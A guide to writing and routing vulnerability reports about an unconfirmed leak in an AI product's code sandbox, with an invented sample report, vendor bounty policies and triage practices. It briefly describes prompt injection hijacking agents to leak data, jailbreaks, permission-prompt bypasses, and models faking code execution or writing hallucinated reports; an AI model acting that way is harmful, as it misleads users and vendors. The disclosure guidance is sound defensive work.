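The report should say "No impact demonstrated" and then give each severity rating with the condition it depends on. "Severity: High (7.7)" omits the condition, which is the only thing the vendor needs to check. Even the sample report that Longpre and colleagues provide for FLARE-AI gives its severity only as "high", so the conditions usually have to go in the description.

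An open scope question asks how far the flaw reaches, when only the vendor can find out safely. Researchers often end a report with "Please investigate the impact", which is hardly a question at all. The vendor already knows that it should investigate, but not which fact would settle the matter or when it has done enough. A useful question names the missing fact, explains why the researcher didn't look for it, suggests where the vendor could find it and says what each answer would do to the rating. For the directory, the most important one could read:

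> Who wrote the files in `/srv/batch`? I did not open them, because they may belong to other customers. Your image's build instructions or your storage system's write records may show who wrote them. If your build process did, there is no impact. If other customers' sessions did, I would rate the exposure of the file names 5.0.

A researcher who asks "Which customers' files are these?" assumes that the files belong to customers, and an engineer who knows that they came with the image may think the researcher jumps to conclusions. The researcher also can't know which records the vendor keeps, so they can only suggest where to look. They should ask for the answer rather than the records, which the vendor probably can't share because they may contain information about other customers.

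The report should start with the question that could end the investigation, which is whether the files belong to the standard image. If they do, nobody needs to find out whether code in the sandbox can read them.

Three or four questions are usually enough. Before adding another, the researcher should consider whether any possible answer would change the severity rating. The answer to "How many people use this product?" wouldn't, so that question can be left out. The answer to "Has anyone else opened these files?" wouldn't either. It would matter a great deal if the files turned out to be customers' work, but in that case the vendor will want to find out without being asked.

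### Data, contact details and disclosure wishes

The researcher can avoid guessing about what they accessed by stating exactly what appeared on the screen, which copies they deleted and when, and what is still in the conversation history. "I accessed no sensitive data" is risky because the researcher doesn't know whether the file names are sensitive. "I accessed customer data" is no better, since it admits to something that may not have happened. Longpre and colleagues changed a label on their form from "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations" because the original seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong.

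The report should say how many file names there were but not list them. Anyone who submits a report to Anthropic gives the company the right to use the contents and to share details with third parties if that helps fix the flaw. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish reports submitted to its main bounty program on or after December 1, 2026 that earn $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix, and researchers can remain anonymous and propose edits that remove identifiers or other sensitive content. Leaving the names out from the start is easier than removing them later, and the vendor doesn't need them because it can list the directory itself.

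For contact details, the report needs only one address that the researcher reads regularly and a note on whether the vendor may credit them by name. A researcher with a good record on a bounty platform should report from that account. *From Reviewers’ Lens* (2025), a study of why bug bounty reviewers reject reports, found that reporters with high reputations got better outcomes even for nearly identical reports. This seems unfair to newcomers, who can only compensate by making their reports easy to check.

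In the disclosure part, the researcher should say whether they have told anyone else and what they would like to publish. CERT/CC asks reporters to mention any time constraints, such as the date of a conference talk. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until they have its written confirmation, so anyone reporting to Anthropic should propose a publication date rather than announce one.

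### Why the report must be unconditional

A report is unconditional if the researcher tells the vendor everything they know without requiring anything in return. Anthropic forbids researchers to demand payment as a condition of disclosure or to threaten to disclose a flaw irresponsibly, and a researcher who does either can lose Anthropic's safe harbor.

The rule is particularly important for an unconfirmed lead, because the researcher is telling a company that its customers' files may be exposed while admitting that some facts are missing. If the report also mentions money, the gaps can look like information held back for sale. "I can share further details once we agree on a reward" would read as extortion even if the researcher only meant that they would like to be paid for more testing. The researcher can remove the suspicion by writing, "This report contains everything I know."

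Researchers may still apply for a bounty. Anthropic bans making payment a condition of disclosure, but it doesn't ban asking about payment. Submitting a report through a bounty program is normally enough to have it considered for one. A researcher who has to ask should do so after sending the full report.

A date can also become a threat. "If you have not fixed this by November 12, I will tell your customers" means the researcher will stay quiet only if the vendor meets the deadline, which is a foolish condition to set when the researcher doesn't know whether there is anything to fix. It is more useful to tell the vendor, "I am speaking at a conference on November 12 and would like to agree with you on what I can say."

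### A complete report on the directory

The product, the sessions and the findings in this sample are invented.

> **Title:** Code sandbox lists the same unexplained directory on two accounts
>
> **Summary:** A script in Example Assistant's sandbox lists a directory, `/srv/batch`, that I did not create. It may be standard material or hold other customers' files. I opened none of the files and have demonstrated no impact. Please check who wrote them.
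>
> **Environment and times:** Website, free plan, model "Example 4", from Ireland. I own both accounts.
> Account A: session 7F21, September 21, 2026, 09:10 UTC; session 80C4, September 21, 14:35 UTC.
> Account B: session 9A3E, September 23, 10:05 UTC.
>
> **Steps:** Open a new session, upload nothing and run the attached script. It calculates a test checksum, lists the names in `/srv/batch` and calculates a checksum of the list. This worked in all three sessions.
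> Expected: only files that I created or that your documentation mentions.
> Observed: 38 other file names.
>
> **Verified facts:** The test checksum was correct, so the script ran. The list had the same checksum each time, so the names had not changed. No installed package owns the directory. The sandbox shows its storage as read-only.
>
> **Inferences:** The unchanged names fit either a standard image or shared storage that nobody changed in those two days. I can't tell which.
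>
> **Verification limits:** I did not open any file or collect sizes or permissions, because the files may belong to other customers. I did not test a paid account, because I don't have one.
>
> **Severity (CVSS 3.1):** I have demonstrated no impact. If these are other customers' files, I would rate the exposure of their names 5.0 (AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:C/C:L/I:N/A:N). If code in the sandbox can also read the contents, I would rate it up to 7.7 (AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:N/A:N).
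>
> **Open scope questions:**
>
> | Fact needed | Why I did not check | Where you could look | Effect on the rating |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | 1. Who wrote the files? | I might have had to open them. | Image build instructions, storage write records | 0.0 if your build process wrote them, at least 5.0 if other customers did |
> | 2. Can code in the sandbox read them? | A test would open a file. | File permissions | For customers' files, up to 7.7 if it can, 5.0 if it can't |
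> | 3. Do you connect this storage to every sandbox on purpose? | I can't see your design. | Sandbox configuration | If you do, Scope may be Unchanged, which would lower 5.0 to 4.3 and 7.7 to 6.5 |
>
> **Data seen and deleted:** I saw 38 file names. I deleted each list on the day I saw it and kept only its checksum. The conversations are still in my accounts. Should I delete them?
>
> **Contact and disclosure:** Please reply through this platform. I have told nobody else and would like to agree on a publication date with you. This report contains everything I know and has no conditions.

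An engineer could start with the first row of the table and might stop there. The remaining parts are useful mainly if the build instructions don't contain the answer, or if somebody doubts that the script ran.

The researcher should adapt the order to the vendor's form but keep facts separate from inferences. In a report to OpenAI, they would also add the system description.

### Text drafted with AI

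Many researchers now let a language model write the report. According to Google, the average report has become three times as long, and the company receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* (2026) reports that the maintainer of curl closed its bounty after receiving dozens of reports that showed no concrete vulnerability. It also quotes Seth Larson, who triages security reports, on a rise in "LLM-hallucinated security reports". A report about an unconfirmed directory can look very much like one of these, so it needs to be free of invented details.

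A model can help with structure and grammar, but even small changes to the wording can misrepresent what the researcher did. Replacing "lists" with "accesses" suggests that the researcher opened the files, and replacing "two accounts" with "multiple users" suggests that the researcher involved other people. The model may also invent a version number or a cause because reports usually contain one.

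The researcher should therefore find the saved output or note that supports each claim in the finished draft. They should delete any claim without support, or move it to the inferences if they believe it. In the sample, the checksums support the claim that the names didn't change. The researcher can recalculate the severity scores in FIRST's calculator instead of trusting the model's arithmetic.

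The researcher may have had to delete the file names immediately, so they should write the report from notes of the path, the number of names and the time. They also shouldn't paste the list of names into another company's chatbot for help with the draft, because that could share customers' data with a third party.

Asking a second model to review the report is not a sufficient check. *From Reviewers’ Lens* tested models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek on bug bounty reports. The models had good overall accuracy but tended to accept invalid reports. They did better when given a list of common kinds of invalid report, so a researcher who wants a model's opinion should include the vendor's exclusions in the prompt. Newer models may be better at this, but no model can check the report against what the researcher saw without the saved output.

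CERT/CC asks reporters to describe how they found a vulnerability and which tools they used. If an AI agent ran the script or noticed the directory, the researcher should include that in the report, along with what they checked personally.

Some recipients do want unverified findings. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unverified vulnerability reports to open-source maintainers who had asked to receive everything in bulk. A researcher who hasn't received such a request should assume the vendor wants a person to have read the report first.

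### The follow-up message

Suppose the vendor replies on September 28 that code in the sandbox can list the directory but can't open the files, because their permissions prevent it. The vendor is still trying to find out who wrote them. This answers the second question, and the researcher should revise the rating immediately:

> Thank you for confirming that code in the sandbox cannot read the files. That answers question 2, and I withdraw the 7.7 rating because it depended on that access. My highest rating is now 5.0 (AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:C/C:L/I:N/A:N), with Confidentiality lowered from High to Low and the other values unchanged. It still applies only if these are other customers' files. If you connect the storage to every sandbox on purpose, 4.3 may be more accurate. Question 1 is still open. If your own build process wrote the files, there is no impact and I have no objection to closing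 the report. I have done no further testing since September 23. If anyone has copied the 7.7 into another system, please correct it there.

In the message, the reporter explains which CVSS value changed and why, so the vendor can dispute that value without reopening the whole discussion. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* recommends the same approach to companies. In its sample reply to a researcher who wants a higher rating, the company explains its score by citing the privileges an attacker would need, then asks what the researcher thinks an attacker could do next.

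The researcher attributes the new fact to the vendor because they haven't verified it and shouldn't try. Opening a file to check the permissions would be the same test they avoided before. If the vendor's answer contradicted something they had seen, they could quote their own output and ask the vendor to explain the difference.

A follow-up belongs in the existing conversation. Microsoft, for example, asks researchers to send later information by replying to the case manager's most recent e-mail. A new report might reach someone who hasn't seen the first one, and there would then be two ratings for the same directory.

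If the vendor later finds that the files came with its image, the researcher can withdraw the remaining rating in one sentence. If it finds that they belong to other customers, the researcher can remove the condition from the 5.0 rating and ask the vendor to change the title to mention that customers' file names were exposed. The title still shouldn't mention an escape, because no code left the sandbox.

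## Who should receive the report?

The directory listing may come from a problem with the vendor's storage system, an open-source component such as gVisor, or the servers that the vendor rents from a cloud company. The model may also have invented the listing, in which case nothing leaked. Different people would handle each of these problems, and a customer inside the sandbox usually can't tell which one they have found.

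Many AI researchers also don't know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer know about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Longpre and colleagues found this when they consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including AI developers, universities, coordinators and bounty platforms, between June and August 2025. Developers often have two or three e-mail addresses for different kinds of report, so a researcher who finds one may still send the report to the wrong address.

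### From the symptom to the first recipient

The best first recipient is usually the company whose product ran the code, because it knows which components it uses and can look inside them. The researcher can go through these questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

1. Did the model only pretend to run the code? This is a problem with the model's behaviour, so it goes to the vendor's channel for model issues.
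2. Did hidden instructions in a file or web page make an agent send data out by a route the product allows? The sandbox may have worked correctly. The report goes to the vendor's channel for agent abuse, or to its security channel if it has no other.
3. Does the flaw also appear in an unmodified copy of open-source software on the researcher's own machine? The software's maintainers should hear about it privately, and so should any vendor in whose product the researcher saw the same symptom. Confidentiality terms may affect the order.
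4. Did the researcher rent the sandbox directly from a cloud company? That company is the vendor, and the report goes to its security channel.
5. Does the company that ran the code have a security channel? The report goes there, even if the company uses somebody else's model or servers.

If every answer is no, the researcher should ask the company for a security contact and turn to CERT/CC if nobody replies.

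The directory reaches the fifth question. The script ran, no data left the sandbox, and the researcher has not reproduced anything at home, so the report goes to the vendor's security team.

The AI vendor should receive the report even when a clue points elsewhere, such as an internal address that seems to belong to the cloud host. The host doesn't know what the vendor meant the sandbox to reach, and may see only a customer's machine doing what the customer configured it to do. Clues about which component is involved can also be wrong, as Vercel's first description of PwnEscape was, and may lead the researcher to the wrong maintainers.

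### OpenAI's channels

OpenAI runs separate public bounties for safety and security, and a suspected isolation failure belongs in the security bounty. When OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, it told researchers to use the security program for issues that let users reach data or functions beyond their permissions.

The safety bounty would suit the second question in the list. It accepts reports of attacks in which an outsider's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information, if the attack works at least half the time. The agents include Codex and the Atlas browser, according to SecurityWeek, and the top reward is $7,500.

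Submitting a report to the wrong one of OpenAI's safety and security bounty programs does little harm. OpenAI says its safety and security teams both triage submissions and may move a report from one program to the other. Bugcrowd hosts both programs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*.

A misdirected report about the model's answers is less likely to reach the right people. The November 2025 version of OpenAI's security rules excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety restrictions), hallucinations and ordinary sandboxed code from the program. OpenAI offers no reward for these reports and directs researchers to a feedback form, but it doesn't promise to forward reports sent to the wrong place.

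OpenAI also lists a disclosure e-mail address beside its Bugcrowd page in the contact file on its website. In its bounty rules, OpenAI tells researchers to communicate about vulnerabilities through Bugcrowd, so the address is best kept for people who can't use it. OpenAI accepts encrypted reports of security incidents too, but the directory is not yet an incident, because nobody has established that customers' information was exposed.

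### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Reports of a suspected isolation failure belong in Anthropic's public bug bounty on HackerOne. Under the May 2026 policy, the program covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope and go to a separate email address. The policy includes no commitment to forward reports sent to the wrong place.

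Anthropic's other bounty would be a particularly bad choice for the directory. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the model's safeguards across many prompts. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to discuss even resolved vulnerabilities without Anthropic's consent. The program's page directs reports of technical flaws elsewhere, but the form it linked to in March may belong to the older disclosure program that no longer takes reports, so a researcher should start from the current HackerOne page.

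Google separates its programs by product. A suspected leak in Google Cloud goes to the cloud program, while Google's AI bounty covers security flaws in its other AI products. Google defines four types of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty, according to Longpre and colleagues, and sends content violations to separate channels.

The Microsoft Security Response Center receives reports of suspected isolation failures. The researcher should name the product and say that the concern is access to other customers' data, so that staff don't treat the report as a complaint about the model's answers. If Google or Microsoft closes a report as out of scope for one program, the researcher can ask which team handles the problem before submitting it again.

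### The study of 264 vendors

Most AI products come from companies with less elaborate arrangements. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI-related categories. They searched for each company's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, through search engines and in *security.txt* files, which websites use to list their security contacts. They coded the policies and used archived copies to trace changes since 2018.

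Researchers found no reporting channel at 96 (36%) of the companies they studied. Another 21 offered only a security contact, such as an e-mail address. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms.

Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI risks in their policies. Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 into three postures:

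| Posture | Companies | What it means for a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | The policy says which AI reports the company accepts, or where else to send them. |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | The company takes security reports but doesn't mention AI. |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | The company has no channel (96) or refuses AI reports (7). |

Vendors whose policies don't mention AI vulnerabilities may still act on a report. Cursor, for example, has fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. A sandbox leak is also a fairly conventional security problem. Every policy that mentioned access to data as an AI vulnerability put it in scope, but only 3 of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaking put jailbreaking in scope. A researcher who got the directory listing with an unusual prompt should therefore report possible access to other customers' data and leave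 the word "jailbreak" out of the title.

However, policies that don't mention AI often offer weaker legal protection. A safe harbor clause appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Researchers should find out whether they are protected before testing, because without such a clause the company may not have promised to refrain from legal action.

The study left out companies with only minor AI features, and Piao and colleagues think smaller vendors of this sort have mostly not addressed AI in their policies. The researchers may also have missed some reporting channels, though someone trying to report a problem would probably miss them too. The policies studied date from 2025 or earlier, before OpenAI opened its safety bounty.

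When a company has no channel for security reports, the first message shouldn't contain the finding, because dozens of employees and contractors may be able to read a general inbox. The reporter only needs to write, "I would like to report a possible security problem in your code sandbox. Who should receive the details?"

Customers of a product built on another company's model may not know whose model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors of such products either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or name the services they depend on and point researchers to the right policies. For a suspected sandbox escape, the company that runs the sandbox matters more than the one that trained the model, and the vendor may be the only one who knows whether they are the same.

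### One vendor or several?

If the directory exists because of a flaw in widely used software, other companies' customers may be exposed too. But telling all of those companies at once would give more people the chance to leak or misuse the idea before a fix exists. It would also waste every recipient's time if the lead is false, although an hour of work at each of ten companies would be worth it to stop a real leak.

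The better reason to start with one vendor is that the others couldn't do much with the report. An engineer at another company can't look up who wrote the files in `/srv/batch` and doesn't know which component of their own product to examine. They need to know the mechanism, and the first vendor is in the best position to find it.

But waiting can leave other companies exposed for weeks. In the JavaScript sandbox case, the vendor took 41 days to reproduce the behaviour. The researcher should therefore ask in the disclosure section of the first report: "If the cause is in software that other companies use, will you tell its maintainers, and when?" The researcher can then use the first vendor's answer to decide whether to tell anyone else. If that vendor traces the files to its own image, nobody else needs to know about them.

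Several groups have proposed faster ways to spread such news. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centres that pass reports to subscribers by tag, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with the name of a Llama model. This would work well for a jailbreak that affects many models, but it would help less with a report about the directory, because the researcher doesn't know which component to tag.

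### Telling the maintainers of a shared component

A researcher who has reproduced a flaw in an unmodified open-source program can report it to the program's maintainers. The report should describe only the local test and give the exact version and settings. It doesn't need to name the AI product, because the maintainers can fix their software without knowing who runs it. The researcher should still tell the vendor, since products can take more than a year to adopt a fix from software they depend on.

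The vendor's terms can restrict what researchers tell a maintainer. OpenAI requires researchers to keep vulnerability details confidential until its security team authorizes their release, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. Read literally, this could delay a report to a maintainer by three months. Anthropic's ban on disclosure before its written confirmation also covers maintainers, but it says researchers are free to report similar vulnerabilities in other organizations' services and that it will never try to restrict this.

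It isn't clear whether an open-source program that Anthropic itself runs counts as another organization's service. The exception probably covers a flaw that the researcher found in their own copy, but sending Anthropic a short e-mail is safer than relying on the exception. Someone who found the flaw at home before testing any AI product has a good argument that no vendor's terms apply to it, and can write to the maintainers at once.

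If the researcher has seen the symptom only in the vendor's product, the vendor should contact the maintainers, because it can identify the component and version and share logs that the researcher will never see. Anthropic may pay $100 for a vulnerability if it coordinates a third party's fix.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) describes how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software. A security engineer reviews each finding, and OpenAI then generally contacts the maintainer privately rather than through public bug trackers. The policy sets no strict timetable for publication, and it doesn't expressly cover flaws that outside researchers report to OpenAI. A researcher should therefore ask whether OpenAI will pass the report on to the maintainer and, if it won't, request permission to do so themselves.

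The researcher needs a definite answer because companies may have little incentive to help their competitors. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that 8, including Anthropic's and Google's systems and OpenAI's security bounty, had some process for coordinating with other organizations. But they found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

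### When to involve CERT/CC

CERT/CC is most useful when a flaw affects several companies and none of them can organize the response alone. One vendor may have a fix ready before another has opened the report, and if the first announces the flaw early, it exposes the second's customers. CERT/CC can contact the vendors and help them agree on a date for announcing the flaw. It can also help when a company has no channel for reports or doesn't answer, and sometimes after a vendor refuses a report.

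CERT/CC is usually the wrong place to report an unconfirmed lead about one vendor first. A report based on the directory is weak on two of the points CERT/CC considers, credibility and the number of affected suppliers. CERT/CC also has no access to the vendor's storage, so it would have to ask the vendor the same question. The case for contacting CERT/CC becomes much stronger if the vendor confirms the leak and traces it to shared software, or if the researcher reproduces a flaw in that software.

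CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's systems. Its form was one of only three in the survey that allowed anonymous reports, along with those of Anthropic and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Longpre and colleagues examined Anthropic's form in July 2025, but the company's current bounty requires test accounts with a HackerOne e-mail alias, so a researcher who wants to stay anonymous shouldn't rely on that finding. If an anonymous researcher leaves no way to reply, an engineer who can't reproduce the directory listing can't ask them for more details.

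Telling a coordinator such as CERT/CC may count as disclosure to a third party. A researcher who has already reported to OpenAI or Anthropic should ask for the vendor's written agreement before involving a coordinator, or ask the vendor to contact one. The researcher should also tell every recipient who else has the report. The coordinators Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted a form field for this, because two organizations may otherwise start the same work separately.

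### FLARE-AI's routing service

FLARE-AI, the form Longpre and colleagues built, can also send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. It adds machine-readable labels to the report. When a reporter names a model, the form suggests recipients, such as the model's developer and the incident databases, and the reporter chooses which of them receive the report.

Longpre and colleagues presented FLARE-AI in 2026 as a demonstration, with commitments from several organizations to connect to it. They tested prototypes with security researchers but left its effect on reporting rates and coordination to future work. No published evidence yet shows that vendors routinely receive and act on reports through FLARE-AI, so a researcher who uses it to write a report should still submit the report through the vendor's own channel.

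For now, the researcher should select only the vendor from the list of suggested recipients. A public database is suitable for incidents that are already widely known, but a report on the directory would show readers where to look for other customers' files before the vendor had checked whether there were any.

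## How do vendors treat incomplete reports?

After the vendor receives the report about the directory, the researcher may see little more than a status and a short message. Vendors organize triage differently, but staff usually try to reproduce the observation, check whether somebody has already reported it and compare it with the product's intended behaviour. They then investigate inside their own systems and rate the result. An incomplete report can fail at any of these steps, and at each one the vendor can check something the researcher can't.

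### From reproduction to rating

An engineer who sees the directory on their own screen doesn't have to take the researcher's word for it. Anthropic won't pay for an issue if the report lacks the detail to reproduce it. But a single attempt can mislead. BruteCat's *StubZero*, an account of flaws in Google's cloud, describes two researchers who sent the same request to the same service. It worked for one and failed for the other because Google had installed a fix on only some of its servers. An engineer who runs the directory script once and sees nothing may also have reached a different machine from the researcher's. The researcher can only try again, but the engineer can find the original session in the logs and test the machine that served it.

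The check for duplicates can cost an early reporter the reward. Anthropic pays for the first report it receives, if it can fully reproduce that report. Someone who sends an incomplete report on Monday could lose the money to someone who sends a complete one on Friday. Anthropic also pays only one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Usually only the vendor can tell whether a strange directory and a strange network address have the same cause.

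Sometimes the vendor is already fixing the problem. Anthropic warns that it is reworking Claude Code's permission prompts for running commands, and that it will probably close reports of bypasses as duplicates if the new design fixes them. These closures may be fair, but an outsider can't verify that.

A vendor's engineers can check whether behaviour is intended by reading design documents and asking the people who built the product, while the researcher has only the public documentation. Anthropic's policy gives an example of intended behaviour that looks alarming. If a user turns on automatic acceptance of edits, Claude Code can change every file in the current folder, and other software on the computer may then execute some of those files. Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility. A vendor that gives such an answer is deciding what it promised its customers, so more evidence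 from the researcher may not change its mind.

The directory report depends most on the internal investigation, in which the vendor can find out who wrote the files. If the files belong to customers, the vendor can search its logs for other sessions that opened them. The main danger is that an engineer reproduces the listing, sees no harm and closes the report as "no impact" before that investigation begins. The researcher wrote "no impact demonstrated", which means the vendor still has to check whether there was any.

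Direct contact with engineers makes this mistake less likely. Google Cloud lets researchers deal directly with its security engineers so that it can reproduce reports and assess their impact faster. OpenAI (2025) says in its CVE policy that its security team may ask the reporter for more information and will share noteworthy progress. A week of silence from OpenAI could therefore mean that the investigation has found nothing noteworthy yet or that nobody has started it.

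A vendor can change a report's rating when it receives new evidence. On March 23, 2026, Google gave one of BruteCat's reports its second-highest priority, then raised it to the highest the same day after he sent new evidence. If a vendor rates the directory before it knows who wrote the files, the researcher should ask whether it will revisit the rating once it finds out.

### Google's two statements about impact

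A vendor also has to decide what to pay when its own staff, not the researcher, find out how serious a flaw is. Google's cloud rules seem to conflict on this. Google judges a report by its actual reported impact, but it also promises that the panel will consider the maximum impact.

Google's guidance on report quality expressly rules out judging reports by "potential impact". Its examples are a leaked API key without a valid attack scenario, which Google often rejects, and a demonstration that code runs in a web page that doesn't show what the code could do.

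In its answers to common questions, Google also says it will reconsider a reward amount if it receives new information, such as a revised attack scenario.

The statements are consistent if Google separates a flaw's real consequences from speculation about other flaws. Google would then work out the worst harm the reported flaw could do in its systems, even if the researcher didn't show all of it, but give no credit for harm that would need a second flaw nobody has found. This is close to the severity ceiling, but Google doesn't state this rule explicitly, and it keeps the decision to pay "entirely" at its own discretion.

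Report quality also affects the amount. Suppose that the directory were in an ordinary Google Cloud product, that Google confirmed the leak, and that its panel classed the flaw as read-only access to other customers' resources. The March 2025 rules list $13,337 for this, which Google then adjusts:

| Quality | What the report needs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional (1.5 times) | Everything in a good report, plus an analysis of the root cause and a proposed patch or other effective mitigation | $20,005.50 |
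| Good (1 time) | Several of these: accurate details, a quick proof of concept, reliable steps, a short analysis and demonstration of impact | $13,337 |
| Low (0.5 times) | Anything less | $6,668.50 |

The directory report could count as "good" because it has details, steps and a script. It could hardly count as "exceptional", since the researcher can't see the storage system and so can't explain the root cause. Stopping at the boundary would then cost the researcher a third of the highest reward, which seems acceptable as long as Google finishes the investigation.

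### The incentive to look

Stopping at the file listing loses the researcher much more money if the vendor pays only for what was demonstrated. Suppose the researcher sees a one-in-five chance that the files belong to other customers, and a confirmed leak earns $13,337. Reporting the listing alone earns nothing, while opening one file earns an average of 0.2 × $13,337, or about $2,667. The payment rule therefore encourages the researcher to open a file, which the vendor's testing rules forbid.

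If the vendor investigates and pays for the impact it finds, the researcher can expect the same $2,667 without opening anything. Opening a file would then not increase the payment, and the researcher could lose the safe harbor. A vendor that wants researchers to stop early therefore has good reason to pay for maximum impact.

The drawback of accepting incomplete reports is that people could send lists of odd folders and wait for the company's engineers to find something valuable. A vendor can limit this by requiring reporters to provide a reproducible observation and try to rule out ordinary explanations, which is little extra work for an honest researcher. Researchers have to trust a company that learns the true impact first and would save money by keeping quiet about it.

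Other vendors leave more of this undecided. Anthropic's policy doesn't cover impact that its own staff discover. Anthropic does offer a discretionary $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk, so a researcher whose lead turns out to be intended but risky behaviour may still be paid. Vercel was stricter and required a live demonstration, but it had authorized researchers to break the boundary. If a vendor asks what an attacker could do next, as HackerOne suggests, the researcher may be able to answer with an argument instead of another test.

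### A partial report that Google completed

Two published cases suggest that Google pays for impact beyond what the researcher demonstrated. PortSwigger's *Flaw left Deployment Manager open to remote code execution attacks* describes how Ezequiel Pereira found a way to call Google's internal services through one of its cloud products. Google paid him the full $31,337 because an attacker might have been able to use the flaw to run code on its internal infrastructure. Google (2021) later gave his report and write-up the $133,337 first prize in its yearly cloud research contest.

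*StubZero* describes the more detailed case. Its author is Arvin Shivram, according to VPN Central's *Researcher Earns $148,337 for Google Cloud Production RCE Vulnerability*. In March 2026 he found that a Google product for connecting business applications returned information about other customers' projects. Some of the e-mail addresses in the results belonged to Google employees. He suspected Google's own teams had connected the product to internal tools, which would have made the flaw much worse. To check, he would have had to go through real customers' data, which Google forbids. He reported what he had on March 21.

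He then tried to set up one of the internal tools in his own project. The attempt failed, but judging by the error message, his request had reached an internal Google system, which rejected it. Google treats such escalations as security incidents, so he asked its security team for permission before going further. The team confirmed that the flaw was exploitable and told him to stop. On April 28 Google paid him $75,000 for a compromise of its production environment, although he never completed the attack.

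Shivram believes Google's investigation found considerably more impact than he had shown. He infers this from the size of the reward and from conversations with Google employees, and he calls the company "oddly vague" about its reasons. His account does establish that Google filled in a missing step of the attack and paid a high reward without making him demonstrate that step.

But he had much stronger evidence than the researcher with the directory. By the time he asked for permission, he had shown that one customer could obtain another's information, so Google knew it had a real vulnerability. A stricter vendor might also have objected to how far he had gone by then. No public account seems to show a vendor starting from a directory listing alone and confirming a breach. Such cases may exist, but researchers mostly write about reports that earned them something, and a vendor that confirms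 a breach may not tell the reporter much about it.

Shivram had earlier reported a leak of internal information from the same product on December 1, 2025, and Google gave the report the highest priority within hours. Six weeks later, he and another researcher extended the attack until they could call an internal Google system. They finished an hour before Google's fix reached its last servers, and Google paid $60,000. Shivram lost nothing by reporting early, and Google considered his new evidence, as it promises in its rules. But the pair earned the reward by continuing to test while Google was working on the fix. A researcher who did the same at Microsoft, which requires testers to stop as soon as they break isolation, could lose both the reward and the legal protection.

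The 2026 payments also suggest that Google has changed its reward rules. Google paid Shivram a follow-up award of $13,337 for "Single-Service Privilege Escalation", a category that isn't in the March 2025 table. It also called the $60,000 report exceptional, but if that award started from $50,000, which Shivram gives as the lowest tier for such attacks, the multiplier was 1.2 rather than 1.5. Researchers should check the current table before relying on the 2025 figures.

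### Why triage teams distrust unproven claims

Google can afford engineers who finish other people's reports, but many recipients can't, and AI has greatly increased the number of reports they have to read. The open-source tool curl is the best-documented example because its maintainer, Stenberg, publishes his figures.

The curl bounty was a success for years. Stenberg told The Stack that it had led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 each. Then people began sending plausible reports, written by language models, about flaws that didn't exist. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes the project's warning that it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time. The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

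A public threat of this kind also discourages honest people with uncertain leads. A tired maintainer may mistake someone who says "I'm not sure this is a vulnerability" for someone who pasted a model's output without reading it. The honest report differs mainly in details such as saved output, session times and a list of what the researcher didn't test, and the maintainer has to read that far to notice them.

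In March the project went back to taking reports through HackerOne because GitHub had not worked well enough. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem by April, although almost every report now involved AI. The project confirmed 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high as the rate in 2024, before the flood. Many of the others described real bugs that had no effect on security.

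Ending the rewards may have driven away people who only wanted money. But in a poll that Stenberg calls unscientific, developers from more than 25 other open-source projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. The end of curl's rewards can't explain a change in so many other projects, and better AI tools probably account for much of it.

Better reports haven't made triage easier. Stenberg says that reports arrive at about twice the rate of 2025. For every 100 reports curl received then, it would now receive about 31 that are vulnerabilities and 169 that aren't. Invalid reports also take longer to reject when they are detailed and well written. He fears that some projects will struggle with the backlog unless more maintainers join.

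These figures explain why a triage engineer starts out sceptical. At curl, about five in six reports are not vulnerabilities, even in a good period. The reports from Project Glasswing contained a similar share of real flaws. A vendor of hosted AI products may have a quite different rate, but its staff probably also reject more reports than they accept.

The flood of reports has also made words like "confirmed" less useful. In May, Stenberg described an AI-written report that listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities" in curl. He found the word "a little amusing" because the AI had done the confirming. An engineer who has read many such reports will give little weight to "confirmed" or "verified" unless the report explains who checked what, and how.

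Curl's recovery is also a limited guide for vendors of hosted sandboxes. Anyone can download curl's source code, so a researcher or an AI tool can test a suspected flaw before reporting it. People outside the vendor can't test the directory this way, however good the models become.

Senders can also reduce the burden. Anthropic says that when it reports flaws in other people's software, it aims to have a person review each report, to suggest fixes where it can, and to send no more reports than the maintainers can handle. A single researcher with five weak leads can follow the same principle by sending the best one and keeping the other four until there is more to report.

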